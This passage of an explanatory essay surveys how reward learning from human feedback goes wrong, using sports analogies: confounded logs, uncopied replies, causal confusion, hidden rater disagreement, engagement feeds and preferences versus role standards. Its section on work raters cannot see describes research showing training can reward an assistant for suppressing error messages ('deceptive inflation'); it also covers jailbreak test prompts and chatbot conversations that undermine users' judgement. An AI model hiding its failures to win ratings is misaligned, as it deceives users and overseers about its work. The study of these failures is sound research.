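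Companies also hold large amounts of historical data on how customers responded to text. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* shows that training directly on such data teaches language models spurious correlations, and proposes removing the effect of known confounders from the reward. This method can't correct for confounders that nobody recorded, such as the exact distance to go on fourth down before the league began tracking the ball.

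### Replies that nobody copied

Logs also have a form of selection bias. A user who copies a reply probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it just as much. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation. If users like 60% of each kind of reply, but copy half of the factual replies they like and a twentieth of the casual replies they like, the copying rates will be 30% and 3%. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as a failure will badly underrate casual conversation.

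The method estimates the probability that the user liked each reply and the probability that this kind of reply would prompt a user to act. The test used existing collections of ratings, with most of the ratings hidden to imitate a log of copying. When uncopied replies were treated as disliked, the reward model explained 12% of the variation in the true ratings on one collection and 55% on another. With the method, it explained 31% and 79%.

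These are large gains, but the researchers simulated the copying. A real log records only which replies users copied, so a 30% copying rate could mean that users liked 60% of the replies and copied half of those, or that they liked 30% and copied them all. The paper's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has already correctly separated the replies users liked but didn't copy from those they didn't like. A developer could check this by asking a random sample of users whether they liked replies they didn't copy.

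### Copying the wrong part of a demonstration

An imitator can predict a demonstrator's actions almost perfectly without learning the reasons for them. A program trained on football broadcasts might learn that coaches punt whenever the punter runs onto the field. Its predictions would rarely be wrong, but it could never decide when to punt, because the punter comes on only after the coach has decided.

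*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) called this problem causal misidentification. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied imitators that rely on the demonstrator's previous action. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the log records ten decisions a second. A program that always repeats the previous action will match 299 of the 300 decisions, but its car will stay stopped when the light turns green.

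More data of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the misleading cue is present throughout. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes similar failures in reward models for three robot tasks, even when the models were trained on large numbers of comparisons. Newer methods collect a different kind of data. *GABRIL* (2025) records where demonstrators look and trains the imitator to attend to the same places. Gaze would help with the bowl, because a person reaching for a cup looks at the cup. It would help less when a person acts on something they remember or expect.

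### Raters who want different things

A reward model usually receives no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on US college admissions. Low-income students badly need to know about Pell Grants, a form of government aid, while high-income students would prefer to read about something else.

Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value when a reply includes information about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including the information is better overall. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. The reward model therefore gives the reply that includes it a lower score, because the comparisons record which reply each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

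Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ in ways the data omit, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, which in this setting is the average share of raters who prefer a reply to each of the others. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Reply B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%, so B comes first even though most raters prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have come first. The majority could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

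The researchers tested the effect on a public dataset in which raters judged which reply was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. The reward model had no information about which criterion the rater had used. The researchers gave the model pairs of replies to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful reply | Correctly judges helpfulness |
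|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy. The reward model estimates a distribution of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score, and the developer judges the reply by a very low quantile of that distribution. A harmful but helpful reply does badly under this rule because its scores are widely spread. The fourth-down study modelled cautious coaches with the same kind of rule.

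*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that the remedy ignores the fact that a rater's tastes stay the same from one comparison to the next. Suppose half the raters love reply X and half hate it, and the same is true of reply Y. If the same people love both, the other half will be unhappy with either reply. If the people who hate X love Y, a chatbot could please everyone by learning which group a user belongs to. The separate distributions for X and Y are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case holds.

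### Work that raters cannot see

In the sports examples, the decision maker often knew more than the analyst, but a person giving feedback to a modern AI system may know less than the system. An assistant can run commands, search the web and write files, while the person rating it sees only a summary or a log. Lang and colleagues show how training can then reward the system for hiding its failures.

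In their example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. In a version with invented values, an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −8, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. Leaving errors visible is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and suppressing them is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.

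A rater who finds nothing in the log about the installation can't tell whether it failed or the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0. A rater who thinks the two are equally likely values the empty log at −4. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, twice as much as installing openly, so training favours suppressing them. Installing openly would score higher only if raters were more than 62.5% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

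Raters can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, training favours long reports that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they call making the work look better than it is *deceptive inflation*. They proved that if standard training on partial observations produces a policy worse than the best possible one, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

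The researchers propose including the raters' beliefs in the model. In four small simulations where the standard method failed, the corrected method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could show how raters valued the two outcomes separately.

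The researchers also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards, provided that no such ambiguity remains. But the simulations used exact beliefs, whereas a developer would have to estimate what each rater suspects about thousands of lines of work the rater never saw. Giving raters the complete record for a random sample of tasks may be more practical, though expensive.

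This error could do more harm in AI than in sport. Harbaugh had no control over what the analysts recorded, but an AI assistant can influence what its raters see, and RLHF rewards it for doing so in ways that improve its ratings.

### Engagement that users regret

Coaches kick too often despite high salaries and a week to prepare, and people scrolling through their phones have less reason to choose carefully. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that maximises use to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of chips because a guest keeps eating them, even though the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

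They model a user as two decision makers. An impulsive one continues to the next item whenever the current item is tempting, which happens with probability *p*. A thoughtful one makes the decision at other times, and also decides whether to open the app at all. After each item, the thoughtful one still wants more with probability *q*. Until it has had enough, each item is worth *v* on average, and the time spent on it could have been worth *W* elsewhere. The expected number of items viewed and the expected net benefit are

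$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The second part of each formula covers the items the user views after they have had enough. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, four feeds compare as follows.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tempting | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very tempting | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
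| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds keep people on the app for equally long, but the very tempting one leaves them no better off than if they had never opened it. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these feeds apart, even if it wants to make its users happy. If the very tempting feed became any more tempting, the thoughtful decision maker would stop opening the app, and use would suddenly fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can vary only how tempting its items are, the level that maximises use always leaves the user with no net benefit.

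Evidence from Twitter supports part of this account. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content, but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

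*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a personalised news ranking that rewarded engagement raised clicks on extreme content by about 20% compared with a neutral ranking. Users with extreme views engage more actively, so they have more influence on what everyone else sees. The clicks alone don't show whether readers regretted them.

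The problem also affects chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the chatbot Claude that could undermine a user's judgement or control. Users rated such conversations favourably, at least in the short term, so a preference model trained on their ratings could learn to encourage them. Some of these users may have been right about what they needed that day, and an immediate rating can't show how they felt a month later.

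### How far the comparison with sport goes

Unlike sport, ordinary life mostly has no public score. Luo and colleagues already knew the rules of hockey, so they could tell that their model had missed the importance of goals. Han and colleagues had no such standard for a good conversation. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week or two later, but people who already like a chatbot will probably both give more hearts and keep using it. Some tasks given to AI systems do have something like a score. For example, a computer program passes or fails its tests, although its owner may also want code that other people can read.

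Last season's records usually describe the game as it is still played, but chatbots change every few months, and people change how they use them in response. Training on evidence can even make that evidence meaningless, as happened when the chatbot began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations.

Ordinary users' lack of expertise is less clearly a disadvantage. They probably make more mistakes than professional coaches, so methods that assume good choices will misread more of what they do. But the simulated short-sighted driver revealed more about her aims than the far-sighted one, as long as the analyst knew how she planned. Learning from ordinary users is difficult because developers don't have an accurate model of their mistakes.

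AI developers can run experiments that sports analysts can't. No league will let a researcher choose at random which teams go for it on fourth down, but Han and colleagues could randomly assign users to chatbots and observe at least a million requests for each version. Even so, hearts are so rare that the 95% interval for the smaller increase runs from under 1% to almost 19%. This interval is also too narrow because the calculation treats every request as independent, although the same user may send many. The same problem arises with plays from the same game. The 28% increase is large enough that this is unlikely to matter.

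Experiments can also help when people choose suboptimally. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a forced pause after every item would leave each decision to the thoughtful decision maker, which sets *p* to zero. Sessions on the very tempting feed would fall from ten items to five, while sessions on the more interesting feed would stay at ten. A platform could test this on a random sample of users to learn which kind of feed it has, though real users might also leave because the pauses annoy them.

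Developers can also ask people what they want. Harbaugh's public explanations were of limited use because he had a job to protect. An anonymous rater has less reason to give a flattering answer, but a rater paid by the task may answer carelessly, and nobody can accurately report on work they haven't seen.

Randomisation deals best with confounding. It can show that a change in a chatbot caused more hearts, but not that the chatbot should pursue hearts. Han and colleagues measured the increase in hearts well, but the same training made the chatbot less helpful by their own measure.

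### Whether preferences are the right target

All these remedies try to recover people's preferences more accurately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. A preference ranks one outcome above another but leaves out the reason, and people's values consist largely of such reasons. Some values may also have no common scale. A person may have no settled view on how much honesty to give up for kindness, yet a reward model that gives every reply a single number has to trade one against the other. And a theory of how to satisfy preferences consistently doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

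"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, instead of being aligned with people's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Sports referees are already treated this way. A referee applies the rulebook, and a league would not try to improve his decisions by asking the crowd which calls it preferred. Similarly, a tutoring program probably shouldn't hand over finished homework, even if students would rate it highly for doing so.

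One reply is that this objection works best against momentary preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues count a user's thoughtful preferences as the real ones. By that standard, a student who wants to pass an exam prefers a tutor who withholds the homework answers. The standard handles this case well enough, but not the case of a user who, after careful thought, still wants help cheating a business partner. Refusing that user requires a standard that doesn't depend on what the user wants. Counting thoughtful preferences as the real ones is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the user's behaviour is also consistent with counting the momentary ones as real.

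A stronger reply is that standards don't remove the need to learn from people's judgements. Lang and colleagues note that raters may already follow a written constitution or specification when they compare responses. They can still favour a response for its length, disagree about what the standard requires, or approve work whose failures they can't see. The people who negotiate the standards can make similar mistakes. An assistant that meets every standard for its role still has to work out what a particular user is asking for, usually from a short message and whatever the user did before.
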